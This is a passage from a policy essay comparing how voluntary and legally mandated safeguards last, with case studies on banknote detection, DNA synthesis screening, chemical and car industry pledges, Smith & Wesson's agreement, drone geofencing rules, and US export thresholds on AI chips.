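On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing his company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomed the proposal and offered to work on shared measures. Developers rarely publish such data, so the exchange was a small act of cooperation. It could also help with Anthropic's promises about rivals, which require evidence of what other companies are doing.

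But Kaplan thinks loss would make a poor limit by itself. It is measured after pretraining, so it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning without breaking its promise. Kaplan also warned that developers could easily game the measure. A company under pressure from rivals would have a strong reason to do so, and those rivals might not find out until its models had pulled ahead.

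## Voluntary safeguards in other industries

DJI's no-fly zones and Anthropic's promise to pause are well known largely because the companies withdrew them, so they can't show how often voluntary safeguards last. Suppose companies run 100 safeguards and withdraw ten. If the press covers eight of the withdrawals and two of the 90 surviving safeguards, a reader will hear of ten cases and conclude that companies withdraw 80% of their safeguards, when the true figure is 10%. Quiet withdrawals have the opposite effect, because they can make safeguards seem to last longer than they do. Few people would have known that Nvidia had lifted its mining limit if a card owner hadn't run a benchmark.

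Safeguards that have survived therefore need as much attention as those that haven't. Two have lasted more than 15 years: software that stops users from opening pictures of banknotes, and DNA suppliers' checks on customers' orders.

### Software that recognises banknotes

Photoshop won't open a detailed image of a protected banknote. It contains the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which checks images for a digital watermark hidden in the note's artwork. When the system finds one, it stops the process and sends the user to a website about the rules for copying money, as Mitchell explains in *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*. Many colour copiers also won't copy a note if they detect a pattern of small rings printed on it.

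Central banks supply the system. The governors of the G10 central banks authorised its development in May 2000, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which now has 35 member banks. The group hires the American company Digimarc to provide the watermark technology under a contract that runs to the end of 2029. Digimarc (2026) told investors that its service revenue fell to $14.1 million in 2025 because the central banks had cut their budget for the work by $1.8 million.

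Software makers get the counterfeit-detection code free, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). They still have to build it into their products and test it, but they don't have to review applications from users who want to open an image of a banknote. Their costs therefore grow little as they gain customers, whereas DJI's workload grew with every pilot who needed an unlock.

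Few customers need a detailed scan of a banknote, so few notice the block. Some designers do need one, and soon after the system appeared in Photoshop, users complained that it stopped lawful work. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* notes that some countries allow people to reproduce currency for certain purposes, while others treat any reproduction as a crime. In the stricter countries, the software blocks almost nothing that a customer could legally do. The central banks say that the system doesn't track users and that independent tests have confirmed this.

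In August 2004 the European Central Bank (ECB) pressed for EU rules requiring makers and importers of computer equipment and software to include the anti-counterfeiting system (The Irish Times, *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*). Adobe still gives the central banks' request, not a law, as its reason for including it, and the ECB still lists such systems among its defences against counterfeiters (European Central Bank, 2025). Vendors need little legal pressure to keep a safeguard that burdens them so little.

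It is less clear how much counterfeiting the system prevents. People found ways around it within weeks of its appearance in Photoshop, and a criminal can use other software. The ECB counted about 307,000 fake euro notes in the first half of 2004 and 311,000 a year earlier, but such totals also depend on policing and on how hard the notes are to print. The central banks describe the system as one layer of protection among several. Outsiders can't measure its coverage, because the Federal Reserve, citing confidentiality agreements, wouldn't say how many vendors used it. A safeguard can last for decades partly because it hinders few people, whether they are ordinary users or counterfeiters.

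### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories buy DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want, and the supplier builds it. Since someone could order parts of a dangerous virus this way, several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common set of checks.

A member's computer compares each ordered gene, and the proteins it could produce, with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins. If the computer finds a match, a trained employee decides whether the match matters, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones. Members also check who the customer is. They ask for more information before filling a sensitive order and can refuse the order.

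Automatically comparing DNA orders with dangerous sequences is cheap, and most of the cost of screening comes from staff who investigate matches. That cost doesn't fall when DNA gets cheaper, so screening can take up a growing share of the price of an order. A supplier that skips it can charge a little less and deliver sooner. But most orders match nothing dangerous, so ordinary customers rarely wait long. Suppliers also have a strong reason to screen, since none wants to sell the ingredients for an epidemic.

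The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. The remaining fifth matters because someone planning an attack needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. Suppliers that do screen can also miss dangerous orders. In a 2023 test, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 shipped them.

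Governments have begun to make this voluntary practice mandatory. In the United States, a 2024 framework covers purchases made with federal research money. A May 2025 executive order directed officials to add ways to enforce it and to plan for screening outside federally funded work, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would go further by directing the commerce secretary to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, as Bergeson and Hutton (2026) explain in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to $750,000. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describes screening as a stopgap while the government develops a broader biosecurity system.

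In October 2024 the UK published guidance that asks suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders but doesn't require it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

Many leading American firms already meet the standards in Cotton's bill, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *CHS commends senators new bill to create federal biotech security framework* (2026). The bill would cost those firms little and remove the advantage of competitors that don't screen. Members of the voluntary system have kept up their checks for 17 years, but they can't make other firms adopt them. The bill would deal with this gap in coverage, which is the system's main weakness.

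### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But the codes didn't say how much pollution a company had to cut. Each firm set its own targets and graded its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

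King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They used government records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

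Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. That test relied on the few companies that joined late or left early, so it couldn't reveal much about the rest. The results are good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, but much weaker evidence that membership slowed it down.

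The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but improvement sped up after Responsible Care began only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have turned their attention to firms outside the programme. If so, the programme did most to reduce emissions among firms that hadn't joined. Other explanations reflect better on members. They may have reported their emissions more accurately at the start, making them look dirtier than they were, or improved in ways that emissions records don't capture, such as preventing accidents.

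King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that sets safety standards for American nuclear plants. The institute had far fewer members, and they faced less competition. It could also turn to a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its findings about a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

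By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, an industry representative told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King has written that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the industry's self-regulation programme (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). Their data end in 1996, so they can't show whether the new version worked better.

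### The carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

In March 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, 25% below the 1995 level of 186 grams. Japanese and Korean makers made similar promises for 2009, and together the three groups sold about 90% of new cars in the EU. Each association had to meet its target as a group, according to DieselNet's *EU*, so no single company would have broken its promise if the group fell short.

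The carmakers made the promise to avoid legislation, as IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) explained. The European Commission reported on their progress every year. By 2003, average emissions were almost 12% lower than in 1995, a fall of about 1.6% a year. The industry then had to cut them by about 3% a year to reach 140 grams on time, but the average new car still emitted about 154 grams in 2008.

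In April 2009 the EU adopted a binding limit of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, phased in between 2012 and 2015 (European Parliament, *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, 2009). Each manufacturer had its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay if it missed it. Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, said in *How Clean are Europe’s Cars?* (2009) that the failure of the voluntary promise had inspired the law. The European Commission (2009) stopped measuring progress towards the old promise once the law was in place.

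Official emissions then fell much faster:

| Period | Average emissions of new cars in official tests | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2008 | 186 to about 154 g/km | About 1.4% |
| 2008–2015 | About 154 to 120 g/km | About 3.5% |

Transport & Environment noted that carmakers were bringing out more efficient models in 2008 partly because of the coming legal limits, but also because of record oil prices and new taxes on high-emission cars.

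Much of the improvement also appeared only in the laboratory. Carmakers learned to prepare cars for the official test in ways that ordinary drivers never would. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 40% more by 2015. The average new car's official figure fell from about 170 grams to about 120 over that period, a drop of 29%. By those estimates, its emissions on the road fell from about 185 grams (170 × 1.09) to about 168 (120 × 1.4), a drop of only about 9%. The law made companies take the target seriously, but it also gave them a stronger reason to exploit a weak test.

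### Smith & Wesson's agreement and the boycott

Smith & Wesson, then the largest American gunmaker, faced more than 30 lawsuits in early 2000, many of them from cities that blamed gunmakers for the cost of shootings. On 17 March it signed an agreement with the US government and several cities and states. The company promised to make safer guns and sell them more carefully, and the cities promised to drop their lawsuits. No law required the agreement, but the parties intended it to be enforceable in court.

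Under the terms summarised in HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*, the company would supply every gun with an external lock within 60 days and an internal one within two years. It would make its handguns hard for children under six to fire, and spend 2% of its firearms revenue on "smart guns", which work only for an authorised user. Dealers who sold its guns would have to train their staff, sell only to people who had passed a safety course, and make anyone buying several handguns wait 14 days for all but the first. An oversight commission would check compliance.

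The National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's main gun-rights group, called the agreement "a futile act of craven self-interest" (NRA-ILA, *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out*, 2000). The Christian Science Monitor's *Gunmakers not about to run up white flag* reported that Smith & Wesson's sales slumped and it laid off workers after the NRA called for a boycott. Many gun owners saw the agreement as a betrayal as well as an inconvenience, and they could easily buy from Ruger, Glock or Beretta instead.

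Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history by a site critical of the gun industry, repeats an estimate that Smith & Wesson's sales fell by nearly 40% in a year. The boycott probably wasn't the only cause. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported in May 2001 that handgun sales were falling nationwide, perhaps because crime had dropped and fewer people wanted a gun for protection.

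That month Smith & Wesson's British owner sold the company for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, an American start-up that had been developing childproof safety devices for guns. The British owner had paid more than $100 million for Smith & Wesson in 1987. The fall in value was smaller than those prices suggest, because Saf-T-Hammer also guaranteed a $30 million debt that Smith & Wesson owed its former owner.

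Smith & Wesson got little in return for its promises. Nine of the cities and counties that signed the agreement had lawsuits against the company, and none had dropped its case on the agreed terms, according to the company's *Form 10-KSB* (2002). Courts were dismissing many such cases anyway, and states were passing laws to block them. Andrew Cuomo, who led the talks for the government, later recalled that other gunmakers had stopped negotiating because they expected George W. Bush to win the presidency and protect them from lawsuits. Bush won, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry broad legal protection.

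By 2002 the new owners were telling investors that the agreement wasn't legally binding and that the government had informally said it wouldn't enforce it. They warned that complying could hurt sales, particularly because no competitor had signed anything similar. This case fits unusually well with the earlier rule about when companies keep a safeguard, because the company expected to lose customers by keeping its promises, and the lawsuits that had made those promises worthwhile were disappearing.

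Some of the promises had always required little of the company. It already supplied trigger locks with its handguns, and it interpreted the rules for dealers as applying only to its own products, according to the Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker*. Smith & Wesson did keep working on one safety feature, a smart gun, after the agreement ended, but someone else was largely paying for it, as with the software makers that block banknotes. In the year to April 2002, the company spent about $1.9 million on researching new products, and a government agency reimbursed $1.3 million of it through grants to develop the smart gun.

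### Why some safeguards survived

| Safeguard | Cost to the vendor | Effect on ordinary customers | Vendors involved | Outside checks | Threat of a law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote detection | Very low | Almost none | Undisclosed number | Privacy tests only | ECB sought one in 2004 | In use for over 20 years |
| DNA screening | Moderate, mainly staff time | Small for most orders | About 80% of capacity | Few | Growing | In use since 2009, with gaps |
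| Responsible Care | Up to each firm | Almost none | 130 to 160 firms in the study | None at first | Strong after Bhopal | Survived, but members improved no faster |
| Carmakers' promise | High | Changes to price and choice of car | About 90% of sales | Yearly EU reports | Explicit | Missed its target |
| Smith & Wesson's agreement | Moderate | Extra steps when buying a gun | One | A planned commission | Lawsuits, which soon faded | Abandoned |

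The safeguards differed most clearly in what they required of vendors and their customers. Software makers and DNA suppliers can run their checks without changing what most customers buy. The carmakers had to redesign their main product, and Smith & Wesson had to ask its customers to accept rules that many of them opposed on principle. Responsible Care also survived as a programme, but it let each firm decide how much to do. A voluntary safeguard can last because it is cheap to do properly, or because companies can keep its name while doing very little.

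It also helps if competitors adopt the same safeguard. Central banks offer every software maker the same code, and most of the DNA industry follows the same protocol. Smith & Wesson acted alone and lost customers to rivals that hadn't signed. But wide participation isn't enough when the safeguard is expensive. Nearly all the big carmakers made the same promise and still missed it.

The threat of a law explains less than might be expected. Carmakers faced the most explicit threat and still missed their target. Each company may have been free-riding on the others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free-riding among the main challenges to self-regulation. DNA suppliers, by contrast, started screening long before Congress considered requiring it.

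Outside checks don't explain which safeguards lasted either. The carmakers had the best checks, with official figures every year, but nobody could penalise a company for a bad result. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can impose penalties as well as inspect. Checks may matter more for whether a safeguard works than for whether it lasts. Nobody publishes a count of the counterfeits that banknote detection prevents, and DNA screening looked much more reliable before researchers tested it with disguised orders.

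Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Even if each condition were either present or absent, five conditions could combine in 32 ways, and five cases can cover at most five. Low cost and little effect on customers also tend to go together, so these cases can't show which of the two helps a safeguard last. The cases were also chosen after their outcomes were known, which makes it easy to find a pattern that fits. A stronger study would list every voluntary safeguard that companies in several industries adopted in a given year, including the obscure ones, and check ten years later which were still in use and still working.

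## Laws on drones and AI chips, and what manufacturers did

A law can make manufacturers keep a safeguard they would otherwise drop. It also gives them a reason to do only what it measures, as European carmakers did with the official emissions test. Drone laws require a radio broadcast in the United States, a warning to the pilot in Europe and an electronic fence in China. DJI sells drones under all three, so one vendor's behaviour can be compared under different laws. The United States set performance limits for AI chips, and Nvidia designed chips to fit just under them.

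### Remote ID in the United States

American law requires manufacturers to help the authorities identify drones, but not to keep them out of any area. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) made Remote ID compulsory for most drones, a broadcast that must include the positions of the drone and its control station. AIN's *FAA Issues Final Remote ID Rule Unmanned Aircraft* (2020) listed three ways to comply: flying a drone with the broadcast built in, attaching a separate broadcast module, or flying without either in areas the FAA has recognised for the purpose.

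Manufacturers had to build the broadcast into new drones by 16 September 2022. Pilots had until 16 September 2023 to comply, and the FAA then put off enforcement until 16 March 2024, according to *Remote ID Final Rule Summary*. The FAA (2022) published its policy on enforcing the manufacturers' deadline only four days before it.

A manufacturer must show that its design follows an FAA-accepted method and file a declaration saying so. The FAA can rescind its acceptance, so a manufacturer that breaks the rule risks losing the American market for that model. Manufacturers must also protect the broadcast from tampering, and the FAA expects stronger protection if hiding a setting from the user isn't enough.

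The rule does require one automatic block, which prevents a drone with built-in Remote ID from taking off if it isn't broadcasting, according to the Academy of Model Aeronautics' *Summary of FAA’s Final Rule on Remote ID*. The block helps ensure that drones can be tracked, but it doesn't stop a drone that is broadcasting from taking off beside a runway.

Drones that weigh 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less at take-off are exempt from Remote ID. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) includes everything attached to the drone in that weight, so clipping a small light to one of DJI's 249-gram Mini drones would take it over the limit. Remote ID gave manufacturers another reason to stay under 250 grams, which was already the threshold for registering a drone when DJI launched the first Mini in 2019. The exemption is awkward because small, cheap drones appeal to beginners, the people DJI's old zones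 mainly kept out of trouble.

Many manufacturers evidently complied with the rule. The ASSURE researchers picked up Remote ID broadcasts from hundreds of flights near small airports in 2023 and 2024, though their receivers couldn't count drones that weren't broadcasting. When someone misuses a drone, the FAA takes action against the pilot. The FAA (2026) reported that in 2025 it fined multiple operators, or suspended or revoked their licences, for flying in restricted areas and near sporting events and emergency crews.

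### In Europe, a warning is enough

The European Union came closer to requiring geofencing. Regulation 2019/945 sorts drones into classes by weight and other features, and sets out what a manufacturer must build into each. Drones in classes C1 to C3, which go up to 25 kilograms, need a function called *geo-awareness*. EASA's *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945*, published by the EU's aviation safety agency, describes three parts:

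- The pilot can load and update data on airspace limits without corrupting it.
- The drone alerts the pilot when it detects a possible breach of those limits.
- The drone informs the pilot of its status, and gives a warning if its positioning system is too poor for geo-awareness to work.

A warning therefore satisfies the law. The regulation mentions blocking only as an option, "if the UA [unmanned aircraft] has a function that limits its access" to some areas. A manufacturer that chooses to include such a function must make sure it doesn't endanger the flight and that it alerts the pilot when it is stopping the drone.

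The technical standard for meeting these requirements takes the same approach. The draft, *prEN 4709-003* from the European standards body CEN, placed alerts in the chapter on requirements and blocking in a separate chapter called "Geofencing option". CEN published the final version in March 2026 as part of its *Aerospace series*.

European regulators did impose hard limits on speed and height. Drones in classes C0 and C1 can't exceed 19 metres per second in level flight, about 68 kilometres per hour. A C0 drone can't climb more than 120 metres above its take-off point, though heavier drones may let the pilot select a different height limit. A speed limit is the same everywhere and needs few exceptions, but some pilots have permission to fly near airports and others don't. If the law had required drones to block flights near airports, someone would have had to run a service to unlock them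 for permitted pilots, which was the part of DJI's system that had become a burden.

The smallest drones get off lightly in Europe too. Class C0, for drones under 250 grams, requires neither geo-awareness nor remote identification.

DJI changed the geofencing on its European products in January 2024. heliguy's *DJI Removes Majority Of Its Drone Geofencing Restrictions* compares DJI's maps of Gatwick airport before and after the change. The old map had five kinds of DJI zone, while the new one had only an enhanced warning zone, which followed the official restriction zone and runway extensions.

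DJI had probably also removed its mandatory no-fly zones around UK airports. The Verge had reported that DJI kept them, but heliguy's maps of Gatwick and Manchester show none, and heliguy lists restricted zones among those DJI was removing. Their removal would make Britain a more useful place to study the effects than The Verge's report suggested.

Britain had left the EU by then, but its regulator, the CAA, was not asking DJI for stricter blocks either. The CAA's October 2023 safety notice, *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS) Geo-Awareness*, warned of inaccuracies in manufacturers' built-in geofencing and reminded operators of their own responsibilities.

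### Electronic fences in China

China's first mandatory national standard for civil drones, GB 42590-2023, took effect on 1 June 2024. It has requirements in 17 areas, including electronic fences (the Chinese term for geofencing), remote identification and emergencies, according to Xinhua's *China publishes first mandatory national standard for civil drone industry* (2023). The standard governs how manufacturers design, produce and test micro, light and small drones, but not model aircraft. Micro drones in China weigh less than 250 grams, a class that American and European rules largely leave out.

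The China Quality Certification Centre revised its rules for certifying drones, *民用无人驾驶航空器系统安全认证规则* (2021), on 18 June 2024. It adopted the new standard as the basis for certification and changed the tests that manufacturers run on finished drones.

DJI has not clearly confirmed that it still uses hard blocks in mainland China, but there is evidence that it does. When DJI announced in November 2025 that it would turn its remaining no-fly zones into warnings, it referred to "international markets" and didn't mention the mainland. NetEase's *盗版大疆APP宣称可关闭GPS、解除120米限高，大疆回应* (2026) reported a newspaper's test from that October, in which an unmodified drone could not take off in a no-fly zone in Fuzhou. DJI responded by warning customers against unofficial software that bypasses airspace controls. This single test doesn't show how many zones DJI still blocks or whether all its models behave the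 same way.

Two more mandatory standards took effect on 1 May 2026. One requires owners to activate a drone under their real name before it will work. The other requires the drone to send its identity, position, speed and status to the authorities as soon as it is switched on, according to Xinhua's *China announces two mandatory national standards for civil drones* (2025). American Remote ID signals only reach nearby receivers, so the Chinese system gives the government a far more complete picture of who is flying, along with a detailed record of where innocent people fly.

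Sixth Tone's *China Mandates Registration, Real-Time Tracking for Civilian Drones* (2025) reports that China required manufacturers to build drones that can't take off if their identification system fails, and that hover, return or land if it fails in flight. Each drone must also store at least 120 hours of identification data that the owner can't delete. Manufacturers got 12 months to add identification modules to existing models.

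Qiao Shanxun, an aviation security specialist, told Sixth Tone that the rules would squeeze makers of cheap, toy-grade drones and could help the leading manufacturers. A large vendor like DJI can spread the engineering cost over many more drones than a small one can. A mandate can therefore benefit the company with the most products to change, and that company may accept the mandate more readily as a result.

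### Penalties for pilots, and a trade in modified drones

China also punishes drone pilots more severely than it used to. The State Council and Central Military Commission's *无人驾驶航空器飞行管理暂行条例* (2023) has regulated drone flights since January 2024. Under a law revised in January 2026, the authorities can detain a pilot for five to ten days for a serious unauthorised flight, Huanqiu (2026) reported. That month they detained a man who had flown a drone over a scenic area in Dongguan without permission, Fang and Ding (2026) reported in *In Depth*.

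Some owners have their drones altered to avoid the restrictions. Sixth Tone reported that modification tools were widely available and some users bought fake flight approvals online. The newspaper test in Fuzhou found that modified software could defeat the block there. In May 2026 the Ministry of Public Security publicised ten cases in which people had tampered with flight controls or helped others get around height limits and no-fly zones (Xinhua's *China vows crackdown on illegal drone flight system tampering* (2026)).

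The heaviest penalties are for people who make or sell the modifications. A court in Shenzhen sentenced a man surnamed Hu to eight months in prison and fined him 5,000 yuan for selling drones with their height and location limits removed, according to Xinhua's *网警侦破非法破解无人机案件，依法严惩“黑飞”幕后推手* (2026). He had made more than 20,000 yuan. The crime, illegally controlling a computer system, carries up to three years in prison, or up to seven in especially serious cases. Someone who only flies a modified drone in controlled airspace may face a fine of up to 500 yuan, though in serious cases the police can confiscate the drone, fine the pilot up to 10,000 yuan and order detention.

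The Chinese mandate seems to have kept DJI's blocks in place, but it can't make them much harder to defeat. A strict block creates customers for people like Hu, because nobody needs to modify a drone that only displays a warning. The blocks can still stop careless beginners, who are unlikely to seek out illegal software before a first flight. But the cases show that a law requiring vendors to install blocks also needs penalties for selling ways around them.

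In August 2025 Beijing declared its whole territory restricted airspace, where every flight needs approval (Beijing Municipal Government, *Entire Beijing Region Designated as 'No Drone Zone'*, 2025). In October 2026 DJI offered to store Beijing residents' drones outside the city for up to a year. Storage was free for owners who had completed the authorities' verification process by a deadline, and cost 199 yuan for the rest. DJI would send stored drones only to mainland addresses outside Beijing (Yang, *大疆针对北京地区消费级无人机推出专属托管服务*, 2026).

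### Whether a weak law can become a ceiling

A mandate sets a minimum, but a vendor that used to do more can cut back to the legal level. In the earlier rule for when a company keeps a safeguard, the law lowers *p*, the chance of a penalty for dropping the stricter version, because the vendor can answer critics by saying it complies. The vendor also has to run the legally required system, so its own stricter one looks unnecessary.

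| | United States | European Union | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What manufacturers must do about no-fly areas | Nothing | Warn the pilot (classes C1 to C3) | Fit an electronic fence |
| How authorities identify a drone | Local radio broadcast | Local radio broadcast | Continuous reports to the authorities |
| Drones under 250 grams | Exempt from Remote ID | Exempt from both duties | Covered by the 2024 standard |
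| What DJI's drones do | Warn | Warn | Refused take-off in a 2026 test |

DJI's European change looks like an example of this. DJI made the change as the requirement to show official map data took effect, and cited that requirement when explaining the change to customers. It replaced the blocks with the kind of warning that the law accepts. But the regulation did not require DJI to remove the blocks, since it expressly provides for drones that have them.

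The European law does less to explain the American change. The United States had no geo-awareness requirement, but DJI dropped its blocks there a year later and then in the rest of its international markets. If the European law had been the main cause, DJI would probably have kept the blocks wherever no such law existed. Its complaints about delays and the work of unlocking drones applied everywhere, and they probably explain more than the law does.

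The European law may still have affected other countries indirectly. Once DJI had built a system around official maps and warnings, it was cheaper to use the same system everywhere, and the company described the worldwide rollout as an effort to standardise. In that case, the minimum safeguards required in Europe became the most that DJI applied to pilots whose governments had never adopted them. DJI's public statements are consistent with this explanation, but they are equally consistent with the company wanting to get rid of the blocks.

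China provides better evidence of what a mandate can do. DJI has argued that responsibility belongs to the pilot, not the manufacturer, but it still sells drones that apparently won't take off where Chinese law requires a fence. However, DJI is headquartered in China, where the government has many other ways to influence it, so it might have kept its blocks there without the standard. A country that introduced a fence requirement now, after DJI had removed its blocks there, would be a better test.

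Lawmakers could avoid creating a ceiling by requiring a block at a short list of sites, such as runways and nuclear plants, and a warning elsewhere. They could also forbid vendors from weakening protections they already have. But this second rule would penalise vendors that had volunteered protections, while rivals that had never fitted a block could continue without one. Companies that saw this might be less willing to introduce safeguards of their own.

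### An American proposal for pilots, and a ban on new models

The FAA is moving towards legal no-fly zones at more places, but it is not asking manufacturers to enforce them. In 2026 it proposed letting the operators of power plants, chemical works, prisons, amusement parks and similar sites apply for restrictions on drones overhead. A standard restriction would normally extend to the property line and up to 400 feet above the ground, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure*. The FAA could impose a stricter restriction where it found a credible threat. The public had until 5 August to comment.

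The site has to justify a restriction by describing its weak points, what a drone could do there and its other security. It must also be able to receive Remote ID broadcasts. An approved restriction would last up to five years. Commercial operators and some others could still cross a standard zone if they broadcast Remote ID, told the site beforehand and passed through quickly.

sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) calls such a zone a "virtual no trespassing sign". Unauthorised pilots could face civil or even criminal penalties. As described, the proposal doesn't make a drone maker show the zone in its app, let alone stop a drone from entering. DJI could add the zones to its warnings, since it now uses FAA data. But the site's receiver would not detect an exempt drone that wasn't broadcasting, and the site's operator would gain no authority to jam or capture it.

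The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) December 2025 listing is much harsher on foreign manufacturers, but it doesn't mandate safeguards either. It stops the FCC from authorising new foreign-made drone models, with some exemptions. Existing DJI models remain legal to sell and use, UC ANR explained. ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* reports that the FCC said the measure would protect Americans and restore control of the country's airspace before events such as the 2026 World Cup.

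The listing depends on where a drone comes from, so a foreign manufacturer can't escape it by adding safeguards such as a block on flights near airports. It also doesn't change the drones already on sale. It could reduce the number of DJI drones over time, but owners may keep old ones longer. UC ANR's specialists said that alternatives to Chinese drones could cost five to ten times as much, and advised owners to stock up on batteries and spare parts. DJI announced a lawsuit against the FCC on 24 February 2026, according to Singapore Management University's *DJI challenges US restrictions again* (2026).

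### Performance limits on AI chips

The United States requires manufacturers to get a licence before exporting AI chips above certain performance thresholds to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets the thresholds. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds. One was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The other was a connection speed to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, so a slow connection makes the whole group less efficient.

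Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its connection to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second, so it reached both thresholds. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. Slowing the connection by a third made the chip legal to export without a licence, and jobs that needed only one chip ran as fast as on the A100. Nvidia said customers could not reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. It later did the same with its next generation, selling the H800 in place of the H100.

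BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the connection speed threshold and added *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that manufacturers couldn't get round the rule by using several small but efficient chips. The controls now covered any chip with a score of at least 4,800. They also covered chips with scores between 2,400 and 4,800 if their density was at least 1.6, and chips with scores of at least 1,600 if their density was at least 3.2. The A800 and H800 now needed licences.

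Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score is 148 × 16, or 2,368, which is 1.3% below one threshold, and its density is about 2.9, a little below the other. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's score, but its memory is faster, and memory speed matters a great deal when a model is generating text. The new rule therefore did much more than the old one to limit training, and less to limit the everyday use of trained models.

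Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip companies in December 2023 against designing around the thresholds. If they did, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20 stayed legal to sell without a licence for another 16 months.

DJI reduced a safeguard to the level that the law accepted, whereas the chip rules forced Nvidia to reduce its products' performance. Both companies ended up almost exactly at the legal threshold. Nvidia did this openly and broke no rule. A regulator that publishes a numerical threshold should expect manufacturers to design for it, and should choose one that still serves its purpose when every product is just below it.

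### Smuggling, reversals and rented chips

The controls also created a market in smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Some of those involved had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

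Because of smuggling, the thresholds are a better guide to what Nvidia sells to China than to what Chinese companies use. But smuggling doesn't prove that the controls failed, because buyers would not pay smugglers for chips they could buy freely.

The government has changed its mind about the limits several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for chips and supplies it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 in return for 25%, and in January 2026 BIS began considering such exports case by case. The H200 has the same performance score as the H100, more than six times that of the H20.

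A mandate is therefore not permanent either. No vendor can lift it alone, but a president can loosen an export rule without a vote in Congress. Nvidia had lobbied for access to the Chinese market, and a share of the revenue gave the government a financial reason to approve sales. A law passed by Congress would be harder to undo, as would a standard that manufacturers had already built their products around.

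Until recently, the export rules applied to the hardware, so a Chinese company could also avoid the limits by renting restricted chips in another country's data centre to train its models. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

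The rule shifts the focus from a chip's location to its user, which is harder to check because a customer can rent through another company. It could still have a large effect. People familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost overseas access entirely. The rule is too new to know whether that will happen.

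### Checking where a chip is

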